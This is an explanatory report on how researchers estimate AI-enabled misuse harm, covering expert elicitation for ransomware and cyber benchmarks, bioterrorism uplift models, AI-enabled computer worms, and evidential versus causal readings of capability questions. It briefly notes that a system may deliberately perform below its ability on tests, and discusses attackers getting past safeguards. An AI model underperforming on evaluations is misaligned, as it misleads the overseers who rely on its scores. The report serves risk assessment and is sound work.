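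The workshop's format may have widened the disagreement, because each group heard only its own members' arguments. Before discussing the 244-minute task, Group A gave an average of 52% and Group B 34%. After the discussions, the averages were 58% and 33%, so the gap had grown from 18 points to 25. A joint discussion might have brought the groups closer, or at least shown whether they would still disagree after hearing each other's arguments.

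Some answers also conflict with the question. Two members of Group A gave a lower probability for the 123-minute task than for the 42-minute one, and one of them explained that the longer task was more tedious and needed less creativity. That may be true, but a system that can solve the 123-minute task can by definition also solve the 42-minute one, so it can't be less useful to the attackers. These experts were apparently judging the task instead of the system that could solve it.

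Other participants noticed the opposite tendency in themselves, to raise their estimate each time because the tasks got steadily harder. Showing the tasks to different experts in different orders would reveal how much of the rise comes from the sequence.

The researchers also learned that their question was too vague. It did not specify how well the company defended itself, how long the attackers had, or whether the AI system could solve the task consistently or had solved it only once. They later settled the question of consistency by requiring nine successes in ten attempts.

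### Nine experts and ten factors

The cyber study of December 2025 was much larger. Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios, from an amateur sending fraudulent invoices to a state stealing weapons designs. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one, a ransomware attack by a criminal group of about ten people on a small or medium-sized company. Language models supplied the estimates for the other eight.

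The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave 400 numbers over two rounds, with four answers per round for each of the model's ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, and gave written reasons. Experienced forecasters led the online discussion between the rounds.

To save work, the modellers did not ask how AI would affect any probability with a baseline of 85% or more. Such a probability can rise by at most 18%, since 1/0.85 is about 1.18. Omitting the question is sensible for one step but riskier for several, because the gains multiply. Four steps at 85% have a combined probability of 52%, so an AI system that made all of them certain would nearly double the attackers' success, but a model that held them fixed would show no change.

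The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that part of the difference may arise because probabilities can't exceed 1. But the experts also raised real uncertainties about quantities that a hacking test can't resolve. Some expected AI to bring in new criminals. Others thought the main obstacle was getting accepted by an established ransomware organisation, and mentioned that one such organisation, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

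The probability that the victim pays was among the most disputed. Several experts found it hard to say what skill at hacking puzzles implied for negotiating a ransom. An expert who thinks the two are unrelated should give the same probability at every skill level. One participant gave identical answers across all the tasks for one factor. This could have been a considered judgement, though Murray and colleagues treat it as an oddity. Another participant's estimate was a third of the baseline, which looks more like an oversight.

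The modellers also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they measured the width of every range and the distance between her best guess and the group's average, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. An expert would score 1 if her ranges always got wider as her best guesses got further from the average. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

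A low score can indicate overconfidence, because someone who finds that eight colleagues disagree with her usually has reason to doubt herself. But an expert who knows something the others don't should keep her narrow range, and she would score low too. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the truth. A high score can also arise for a trivial reason if the calculation mixes dollar amounts with probabilities, because dollar amounts are bigger numbers and so have both wider ranges and larger differences.

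Expert estimates tied to BountyBench rose more steeply with task difficulty than those tied to Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or the five tasks taken from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. These explanations can't be separated with this data because experts estimated each factor using only one of the two benchmarks. Asking some experts to estimate the same factor with both would help.

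### Placing a real system on the curve

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in neat order of difficulty, so the modeller has to convert their results into a single "hardest task". The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of came from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It had found the flaws in the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The modellers then count up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stays within that total:

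1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105

Adding 15 would take the sum to 120, so the model treats Codex as a system that solves tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. Codex had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. The experts were therefore describing an imaginary system quite different from the real one.

Codex also had three attempts at each task. A system that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts, far below the 90% that the experts were told to assume. Murray and colleagues note that this somewhat overstates the system's ability, but they expected newer systems, which were missing from the benchmark's published results, to do better.

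The final conversion seems to contain a slip. The human experts had considered only five of the BountyBench tasks, so the modellers had to move down from task 14 to the nearest of those five. They chose a flaw in a program called LibreChat and gave its rank as 13, but their own list ranks it 16th, which is above task 14. The nearest task below 14 that the experts had considered is ranked 3rd, and using it would probably lower the human estimates of what AI added in 2025.

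For Cybench, the modellers used the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about 99% of the tasks that took the fastest humans under 21 minutes, 50% of those that took between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. Its position on the human experts' curve is therefore an 11-minute task, the hardest one the experts had considered that the model could reliably solve. This position doesn't reflect its success on half of the 21-to-90-minute tasks.

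How much reliability matters depends on the step. An attacker who can retry unnoticed doesn't need a reliable system. If each attempt works half the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. But if a single failure alerts the security team, the attacker does need a reliable system, so the same 90% threshold can't suit both cases.

### Skills that the benchmarks don't test

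Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information, even though an amateur who redirects invoices depends on it almost entirely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable benchmark for such steps and relied on experts to extrapolate from technical tasks.

That extrapolation assumes that an AI system's skills improve together. The experts' discussion included a reason to doubt this. Earlier systems got most of their abilities from training on large amounts of text, so a system that was better at programming was usually better at writing and negotiating too. Developers now add a lot of training on problems with checkable answers, which can produce a system that is excellent at technical work but no more persuasive than its predecessor. Two systems with the same Cybench score could then differ widely in how much they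 help with a fraudulent email, but the experts' curve would give both the same probability.

A developer can also weaken the connection by training a system on the benchmark's own tasks or very similar ones. The score then rises without a matching rise in the ability to attack real companies. A score can also be too low if testers fail to get a system's best performance, or if the system deliberately performs below its ability. Murray and colleagues regard this last problem as especially serious for a large set of risk models, because one score that is too low would lower the estimates in all of them.

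The curves also assume that attackers can use all of the system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past its safeguards. That factor should apply only to the uplift, since attackers who are blocked still succeed at the baseline rate. Suppose AI raises a step's probability of success from 25% to 60%, and half of attackers get past the safeguards. The average probability is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 42.5%. Multiplying the full 60% by 0.5 would give 30%, which leaves out the blocked attackers who succeed without AI.

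### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark becomes saturated when the strongest systems solve nearly all its tasks. Cybench was quickly approaching saturation. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20%, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55% of the tasks its developer ran. If scores had kept rising at the pace of those eight months, they would have reached 100% around August 2026. BountyBench was further from saturation, since the best system in the study had found only 12.5% of its flaws.

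Scores from 2025 can't show where the much stronger systems of late 2026 fall on either curve. Given the pace of improvement, the Cybench curve quite possibly no longer distinguishes between the best of them, and a modeller should check current results before using it. The curve in the cyber study ends at the 38th of 42 ranked tasks. Any two systems that reliably solve that task get the same probability, even if one is far more useful to an attacker. For such systems, the experts' answer for that task is better read as a minimum.

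A curve can also fail to distinguish between systems long before it ends. In the pilot, the average answer was 36% for the 42-minute task and 35% for the 123-minute task. A system that advanced from the first task to the second could solve problems about three times as long, but the model's estimate of risk would not rise.

Saturation also makes the experts' work useful for less time. They spend up to a month of part-time effort completing one risk model. That effort is meant to be worthwhile because their estimates also cover systems that don't exist yet, but they may do so for only a year or so if scores rise as fast as they did in 2025. The old curve can still be used for weaker systems, including freely available ones that criminals can run without a company's safeguards.

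### Richer indicators

Murray and colleagues defend benchmarks by arguing that the alternatives also have serious limits. An uplift study, which compares people working with and without an AI system, measures something much closer to the step itself. But such studies are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one in which a state's best hackers attack a weapons manufacturer. They also measure only existing systems, while experts can consider a benchmark task that no system has yet solved.

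The argument about future systems is good, but it applies to the part of the curve where experts have the least evidence. In the pilot, the two groups were one point apart on the easiest task and 34 points apart on the hardest. Murray and colleagues concluded from this that building more hacking puzzles would not help. They recommended tests that resemble the steps of a real attack, and research into why experts disagree about what a test shows.

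Using several benchmarks for each step would cover more skills but require too many estimates from the experts. If each benchmark has five levels, one benchmark requires five estimates per factor, two require 25, and three require 125. With three benchmarks, a model with ten factors would need 1,250 estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore plan to use latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a statistical model infers from several measurements. For example, a system's scores on five hacking tests could be combined into one estimate of its ability to exploit software. Experts would then give estimates for only a few levels of that ability, and the modeller could replace a saturated test with a harder one without repeating the whole elicitation.

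The experts would still have to know what a given level of the latent variable means in practice, and a number inferred from five tests is harder to picture than a single task. Murray and colleagues also want to use incident reports, uplift studies and red-teaming, in which specialists try to elicit harmful behaviour from a system. They hope to publish predictions of uplift studies' results before those results arrive. If a curve implied that a system would raise novices' success rate at a step from 25% to 60%, and a trial found that it rose only to 30%, the modellers would know which part of the model to correct.

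## Estimating harm if an AI system reaches a stated capability

A benchmark curve links a computer task to one step of an attack. Some researchers instead describe a study that nobody has run yet, suppose that it gives a particular result, and ask experts how likely a real-world disaster would then be. A question of this kind about hospitals might read:

*Suppose a trial in 2027 finds that 30% of amateur hackers with access to the best AI systems can encrypt the files of a test hospital, compared with 5% of those without access. What is the probability that criminals will shut down at least ten hospitals in 2028?*

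If experts answer before the trial, a company or regulator knows in advance which results should worry it. But the experts have to account for everything that happens between the trial and the disaster, either in their heads or with a model.

### From a laboratory trial to an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a model to link AI capabilities to harm. It considers attacks in which one person or a very small group releases a virus to start an epidemic. The main condition is that a randomised trial finds that AI systems raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points, and that another trial finds that AI systems enable such graduates to write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores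 at 7 out of 9 on average.

The model multiplies the inputs below for each of three groups of people and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by a 20% chance that a release grows into an epidemic.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
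| Could make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles and the police | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, baseline | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 in a million | 0.06 in a million | 0.02 in a million |

The published summary labels the fourth row as the share of people the authorities would catch or stop, but the results fit better if it is the share who would evade them. This row is also the same with and without AI, even though half of the condition concerns planning an attack.

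When Righetti simulated the model with a range for each input, the annual probability of an epidemic rose from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Multiplying the rounded inputs gives similar figures, 0.17% and 1.4%. The trial itself would justify changing only the graduates' figure, from 1% to 11%, which raises the result from 0.17% to 0.57%. The remaining two-thirds of the increase comes from Righetti's judgements that AI would also help PhDs and people without a science degree, and that twice as many people in the two larger groups would try.

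The estimate of annual deaths rises from 2,000 without the AI systems to 14,000 with them, and Righetti values the difference at about $100 billion. Both death estimates are medians of simulated results. The 90% range with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Expected harm is the mean, which is much higher than the median. If the results are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the mean would be about 9,000 deaths without the AI systems and 80,000 with them.

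Six experts and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%. GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents these figures as Righetti's own conclusion.

### Asking for the final risk directly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) leaves out the intermediate steps between capability and harm. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had several stated capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

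The experts then considered countermeasures, including mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on the AI systems. With these in place, their estimates fell back close to the baseline, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the survey. The experts did not expect the capabilities before 2030, but tests soon indicated that AI systems already had some of them. An expert who gave 0.3% because she thought the capabilities were years away should therefore raise that figure. She can't work out by how much from the survey, because its 1.5% estimate is for AI systems that have the whole set of capabilities.

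The fivefold increase is similar to Righetti's, but the two results are not independent because Righetti used answers from this survey to set the model's inputs.

A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared forecasts with a real result. Its 77 forecasters predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues described earlier. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. After learning this, 65 of the forecasters re-estimated the risk of a major outbreak. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

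The forecasters also considered a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial with newer systems. If 25% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet-only group, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%, about twice the earlier level. If 50% succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%. It is reasonable that the risk rises less than laboratory success, because lack of skill is only one of the obstacles an attacker faces.

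A forecaster's conditional probabilities can be checked against her overall probability, which should equal their average, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Suppose she gives a 0.3% probability of harm if 5% succeed and 0.7% if 25% succeed, and thinks the first result has a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance. Her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 0.7% = 0.34%. If she says 0.2%, she needs to change at least one answer. A group's median answers needn't pass this check, because each median may come from a different person.

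### Computer worms, estimated in two ways

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much AI could add to the damage from worms that encrypt or destroy data. They put the cost of the two best-known examples, both from 2017, at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both worms used tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call such tools "elite exploits", meaning that they work without any action by the victim, give the attacker extensive remote control, and are effective against more than 10 million systems.

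The condition is that a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The first wave of the survey had responses from 13 superforecasters and eight experts, and the second had responses from 13 superforecasters and four experts. The first wave included direct questions about the final risk.

| Direct estimate for 2026 | Baseline | If the condition holds | Ratio |
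|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, median expert | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| The same, median superforecaster | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all such worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| The same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The ratios agree fairly well, but the levels are less convincing. Past attacks imply damage of about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti consider baselines ten times higher implausible. The form of the question may explain part of the gap. Respondents divided their probability among bands of damage, each ten times larger than the last, and the median superforecaster put 0.1% on damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If such a disaster costs $5 trillion, that band alone adds $5 billion to expected annual damage. Few people can tell a 0.1% probability from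 a 0.01% one, but the smaller figure would add only $0.5 billion.

For the decomposed estimate, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the probability that its members can make a worm by the probability that at least one would be willing to release it. They then combine the results as a noisy-OR gate without a leak would, to get the probability of at least one attack in a year.

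Multiplying the median baseline answers for each class shows how differently the groups see the danger. Hobbyists and moderately skilled hackers add almost nothing to it at baseline.

| Annual chance of an attack at baseline | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal teams of about ten | 0.1% | 0.03% | 11% |
| States with teams of about 100 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| States with teams of about 1,000 | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
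| Any class | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Halstead and Righetti report that they, the experts and the superforecasters broadly agree on the order of magnitude of the risk. This is loose agreement, since 4% and 38% are within a factor of ten. Despite it, the experts mainly fear the most capable states, while the superforecasters mainly fear criminal teams and less capable states, largely because they put the probability that a criminal team would be willing to attack at 90%, against Halstead and Righetti's 4%. A government would respond very differently to these two views. Some of the agreement also results from the method, because where evidence was weak, Halstead and Righetti had moved their own estimates of capability towards the survey's answers.

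The model also fits the condition poorly, because it treats everyone in a class as equally able, while the condition is about a share of individuals. Suppose that 25% of 10,000 hackers can develop the exploit and 8% of those can do the rest of the work, so that 2% can make a worm. If two of the 10,000 are willing and willingness is unrelated to skill, the chance that at least one of them is able is 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%. If 100 are willing, it is 87%. The model gives about 2% in both cases, because it includes only that at least one hacker is willing, not how many are. Halstead and Righetti write that a separate input for the number of actors might have been better.

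Respondents who answer directly can allow for the number of hackers, so their answers are a useful check on the model. A proper comparison requires questions about the same event, but here the direct question was about attacks costing at least $10 billion, while the model covered the first major attack, with damage anywhere from $1 billion to $150 billion.

### Learning that AI can do something, or making it able to

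Experts can read the "if" in all these questions in two ways. On the evidential reading, an expert imagines learning the trial's result. She infers that AI has advanced faster than she expected, that it can probably do other dangerous things, and that defenders probably have better tools too. On the causal reading, she imagines that someone has given AI systems this one ability and that the rest of the world changes only as a consequence.

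For the evidential reading, the modeller conditions on a node's value in the Bayesian network, which also changes the probabilities of the node's parents. For the causal reading, the modeller fixes the node's value and removes the arrows leading into it, so the parents' probabilities stay the same. Jackson and colleagues mention the mathematics for this, which is computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-calculus. It writes the evidential probability as P(harm | capability) and the causal one as P(harm | do(capability)).

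In an invented example, AI progress over the next two years has a 30% chance of being fast and a 70% chance of being slow. A trial has an 80% chance of finding the capability if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. In both cases, the capability triples the annual risk of a major attack. If progress is slow, the risk rises from 2% to 6%. If progress is fast, attackers also have other new tools, and the risk rises from 6% to 18%.

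Finding the capability makes fast progress much more likely. Its probability rises from 30% to 0.24/0.31, or 77%. The two readings then give:

evidential: 0.774 × 18% + 0.226 × 6% = 15.3%

causal: 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 6% = 9.6%

The difference can also go the other way. If fast progress mainly helps defenders, so that the risk under fast progress is 1% without the capability and 3% with it, then a system reaching the capability is evidence of better defences as well as more capable attackers.

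| Other effects of fast progress | Reading | Without the capability | With the capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly help attackers | Evidential | 2.3% | 15.3% | 6.5 |
| Mainly help attackers | Causal | 3.2% | 9.6% | 3 |
| Mainly help defenders | Evidential | 1.9% | 3.7% | 1.9 |
| Mainly help defenders | Causal | 1.7% | 5.1% | 3 |

Two experts who agree about everything in this example could therefore read the question differently, with one reporting that the capability multiplies the risk by 6.5 and the other reporting 3.

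A government that wants to know how worried to be after a trial needs the evidential answer, while a developer deciding whether to train or release a system needs to know what its decision would change. Suppose progress mainly helps attackers, the trial finds the capability, and developers then remove it from all their systems. The risk falls from 15.3% to only 5.1%, because progress is probably still fast. Someone who read the table's evidential figures as causal would wrongly expect 2.3%.

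The worm study mixes the two readings. Some respondents commented that if moderately skilled hackers had this capability, stronger attackers might have become more capable too, which suggests that they were treating the condition as evidence. The model's formula assumes that defenders gain nothing, which fits neither reading because defenders could use the same AI systems to find and repair flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to benefit more for the first weeks or months, while users are slow to install repairs, and consider the longer-term effect unclear. Their baseline also assumes no further improvement in AI, so the comparison may attribute the effects of general progress to the capability.

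Modellers can reduce confusion between the evidential and causal readings by asking a separate question for each. The evidential question could be, "Suppose you learn that the trial had this result. Given everything you infer from it about AI and defences, what is the risk?" The causal question could be, "Suppose a developer uses special training to add only this ability to today's systems. What is the risk?" Asking experts what else they assumed would show whether they noticed the difference.

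### Who gets the system, and whether anyone can check

The harm also depends on who can use the system. Halstead and Righetti told respondents to assume that developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without any safeguards, so anyone could run it privately. They also asked about two other policies. In one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. In the other, selected defenders get unrestricted access four months before everyone else. The median expert and superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many worried that capable attackers would steal the weights, and several doubted that four months was long enough to repair the flaws. The 41% estimate therefore assumes open release without safeguards, and does not apply to a system that only approved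 organisations can use.

This became a practical question in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. Mythos wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The median expert had expected AI to meet the study's condition in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, although a later chapter of the study gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a freely available system like Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the condition.

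They do not go as far as saying that Mythos met the condition. They reason that none of the exploits Anthropic described had all the features of an elite exploit, that Anthropic's own specialists had produced them with large computing budgets, and that nobody had publicly released a version without strong safeguards. But the condition as written requires only that a study finds a certain result among people with access, and researchers could run such a study on an unreleased system. Respondents who thought the condition included public release would have expected it to be met later than those who did not.

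A condition can be vague even if it gives a precise percentage, because a trial's result only estimates the true effect. Suppose a trial like Righetti's has 75 people in each group, and 1% succeed without AI and 11% with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be from about 3 to 17. An expert who treats 10 points as the true effect will give a narrower range than one who allows for chance. The question should either state the size of the trial or say that the true effect is 10 points.

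Many of these conditions will never be tested. A study in which hundreds of people try to build influenza viruses would be dangerous, and a company may add safeguards before anyone measures what its system could do without them. The worm study's condition also had a deadline of the end of 2025. If no study met it by then, nobody can score the 41% estimate, regardless of how many worms appear in 2026.

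Researchers can at least score forecasts of trials that take place, as Parry and colleagues did. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the laboratory results had put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The middle half of these 15 estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, so even the forecasters who best predicted the trial disagreed about the harm.

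## Choosing experts for each part of the model

A forecaster who accurately predicts the results of laboratory trials may know little about terrorists' motives or how epidemics spread. A misuse model covers all these subjects, so the modeller has to decide who should answer which questions.

### What each node requires

Even the small hospital model draws on several fields.

| Node | What an expert has to know | Who is likely to know it |
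|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | What criminals earn, what deters them and how they pick targets | Criminologists, analysts who follow ransomware groups |
| Attackers enter the network | How hospital staff handle email and which software is out of date | Security testers, hospital IT staff |
| They reach the server and encrypt the files | How malicious software spreads and how security teams notice it | Specialists who respond to attacks |
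| Harm per success | How ransom negotiations go and what cancelled treatment costs | Insurers, health economists |
| Change in each node with AI | What the AI system does reliably and how attackers would use it | People who test AI systems and also know the field in question |

A specialist who has never used an AI system can estimate the baseline for her node. To estimate the uplift, she also has to understand AI, and few people know both subjects. A biological model covers even more subjects, including growing viruses, terrorists' motives and the spread of disease. Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both AI and biology than both AI and cybersecurity, because AI has less in common with biology.

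Finding someone who can answer every question is harder still. Suppose that one in five cybersecurity specialists understands AI systems well, one in five knows the ransomware business and one in five knows what attacks cost hospitals. If these kinds of knowledge are unrelated, only one in 125 specialists has all three. With these invented figures, a group of 43, the number Murray and colleagues approached, has a 71% chance of including nobody who could answer every question.

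The experts at the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw the same shortage. They thought meaningful estimates require people who know both the risk domain and AI development, and that such people are even rarer than good domain experts. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as more people learn how AI systems work in practice. Until then, it makes sense to reserve these people for the uplift questions and ask other domain experts for the baselines.

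### One panel for every node

Murray and colleagues kept the same experts for the whole model, because answering one question often helps with another. An expert who has just worked out how attackers get into a network can better judge how many will try. She also has the same attackers and hospitals in mind throughout, so her answers all describe the same scenario.

The drawback is that everyone has to answer questions outside their field. The cybersecurity experts in the ransomware study, for example, had to judge ransom negotiations. When a panel gives every member equal weight on every node, guesses can outweigh informed estimates. Suppose three of nine experts know what attacks cost hospitals and put the harm at $3 million per successful attack, while the other six guess $9 million. The average is $7 million, which raises the model's expected harm from $6 million to $14 million a year.

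The modeller can ask experts how well they know the subject of each node, then check whether the result changes when only the better-informed answers count. This is simpler than letting experts skip questions they can't answer, which leaves gaps that make their estimates harder to combine.

### Separate panels with an agreed structure

The modeller can instead recruit a panel for each subject. In the ransomware study, five panels of nine people, each covering two of the ten factors, would have reduced each person's work from 400 numbers to 80, but the study would have needed 45 experts instead of nine.

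Separate panels can also produce numbers that can't sensibly be combined. For example, one panel might imagine attacks on small clinics while another estimates the damage to large hospitals. The statisticians Jim Smith, Manuele Leonelli and Martine Barons have studied how to prevent this. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015) describes an approach in which the panels first agree on how the quantities in the whole system depend on one another (the dependence structure). Each panel is then responsible for its own part and provides a few summary numbers. According to *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017), an agreed structure and a few summaries are often enough to define a coherent system.

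The summaries are usually moments, meaning the average of a quantity, the average of its square, and so on. Suppose the harm from an attack depends on T, the number of days before the hospital gets its files back. A panel of health economists estimates the harm in millions of dollars as:

harm = 0.2 × T + 0.008 × T²

The squared term reflects costs that rise faster as the outage goes on. A second panel, which knows how hospitals restore their files, expects an average of 10 days with a standard deviation of 5. The average of T² is therefore 10² + 5² = 125, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 + 0.008 × 125 = $3 million. Using only the average of 10 days would have given $2.8 million. Neither panel needs the other's expertise, so the economists can estimate what cancelled operations cost without understanding backups.

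This works because the formula is a polynomial, a sum of powers of T, and because the two panels' uncertainties are unrelated. If both depend on a third factor, such as how useful AI is to attackers, the panels have to give their summaries for each possible value of that factor. In the earlier hospital example, where the AI system might be of little use or very useful to the attackers, multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gave eight successes a year instead of ten. Two panels that each reported only an overall average would cause the same error. They can avoid it by answering separately for the two cases, with AI specialists supplying the probability of each.

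New data can also make one panel's revisions depend on another's. Suppose one panel estimates how often attackers enter a hospital's network and another estimates how often those attackers go on to encrypt files, but hospitals report only the encryptions. If they report more than expected, at least one estimate was probably too low, but the panels can't tell which from this number alone. They have to revise their estimates together, or the hospitals have to start counting break-ins.

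Moments are enough to calculate the expected harm, but Murray and colleagues also want to state the probability that annual damage exceeds a certain amount. For that, the panels would generally have to supply whole distributions.

*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) applies the approach to a real policy problem. When a panel member or an outside auditor questions a number, the panel that supplied it explains the data, models and judgements behind it. Each panel can update its own summaries when new information arrives, and the system then recalculates its scores for the possible policies without anyone rebuilding the model. Separate updates would suit AI risk models well, because estimates of AI capability go out of date much faster than estimates of what a hospital loses in an attack. The AI specialists could revise their part after each major AI release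 without the health economists having to revise theirs. The agreed structure would still need review, since a new AI system might enable a kind of attack that the structure leaves out.

### Sorting 272 experts by field

To assign experts to panels, the modeller has to know each expert's area of expertise. The June 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had experts identify their own. The study recruited 272 people from 37 countries through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, a public form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The response rate is known only for the invitations and nominations, where 163 of 826 people completed the survey.

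Of the 227 participants with a recorded type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations. Twelve worked in government and nine at leading AI companies, so the results provide little evidence on whether people with a stake in the industry answer differently.

Participants rated severity only for the risks they considered themselves expert in, which they chose from a list of 24. The number of raters per risk varied widely, as these examples show.

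| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise |
|---|---|
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 |
| Governance failure | 155 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 93 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 |
| Environmental harm | 34 |

The average participant claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, which suggests that participants defined expertise generously. The categories are also much broader than the nodes of a risk model. Someone who studies malware and someone who studies biological viruses could both claim the category of cyberattacks and weapons, although neither could necessarily answer questions meant for the other. A modeller could use the study to find possible panel members, but would still have to ask what each of them knows.

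The design can't show whether expertise changed the severity ratings, because participants rated only risks within their declared fields. All participants also chose, from the full list of 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. Excessive reliance on AI systems ranked eighth in these choices but only 20th in the specialists' severity ratings. The researchers suggest that risks outside people's own fields may be more salient to them, or that the severity scale missed some of what worried them. The two questions also differ, since someone can worry most about a likely harm that is not the most severe. Asking each participant to rate two randomly chosen risks outside their fields would have allowed a direct comparison.

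Specialists may also overestimate the dangers they study. The researchers warn that their participants may be especially worried about their own fields, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts. Participants gave cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional measures. The researchers say comparable estimates from forecasting tournaments were between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But the tournaments counted only disasters with around 800 million deaths, while the study's threshold was one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage of other kinds. We therefore can't tell from the gap how much specialists overestimate the risk, if they do at all.

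### Subject experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought the two groups together to consider 59 questions related to long-run threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that about half of the 170 participants were superforecasters and half were subject experts. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and finally debated them in mixed groups before answering again. The two groups still disagreed substantially about biological catastrophes. According to the 272-expert study, subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

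The pattern may not hold for every node. In Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms, the experts gave higher estimates of the final risk than the superforecasters did, but the superforecasters were far more worried about criminal teams. A modeller who lowered all the experts' answers would have widened the disagreement about those teams.

Nobody can yet score forecasts about the rest of the century, so the evidence on accuracy comes from shorter-term questions, and it gives neither group a clear advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015 showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who forecast much better than others. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, but also that forecasting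 skill does not necessarily carry over from one field to another.

Forecasting skill may not have carried over to predictions of AI progress. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared predictions of benchmark scores with the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. In the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

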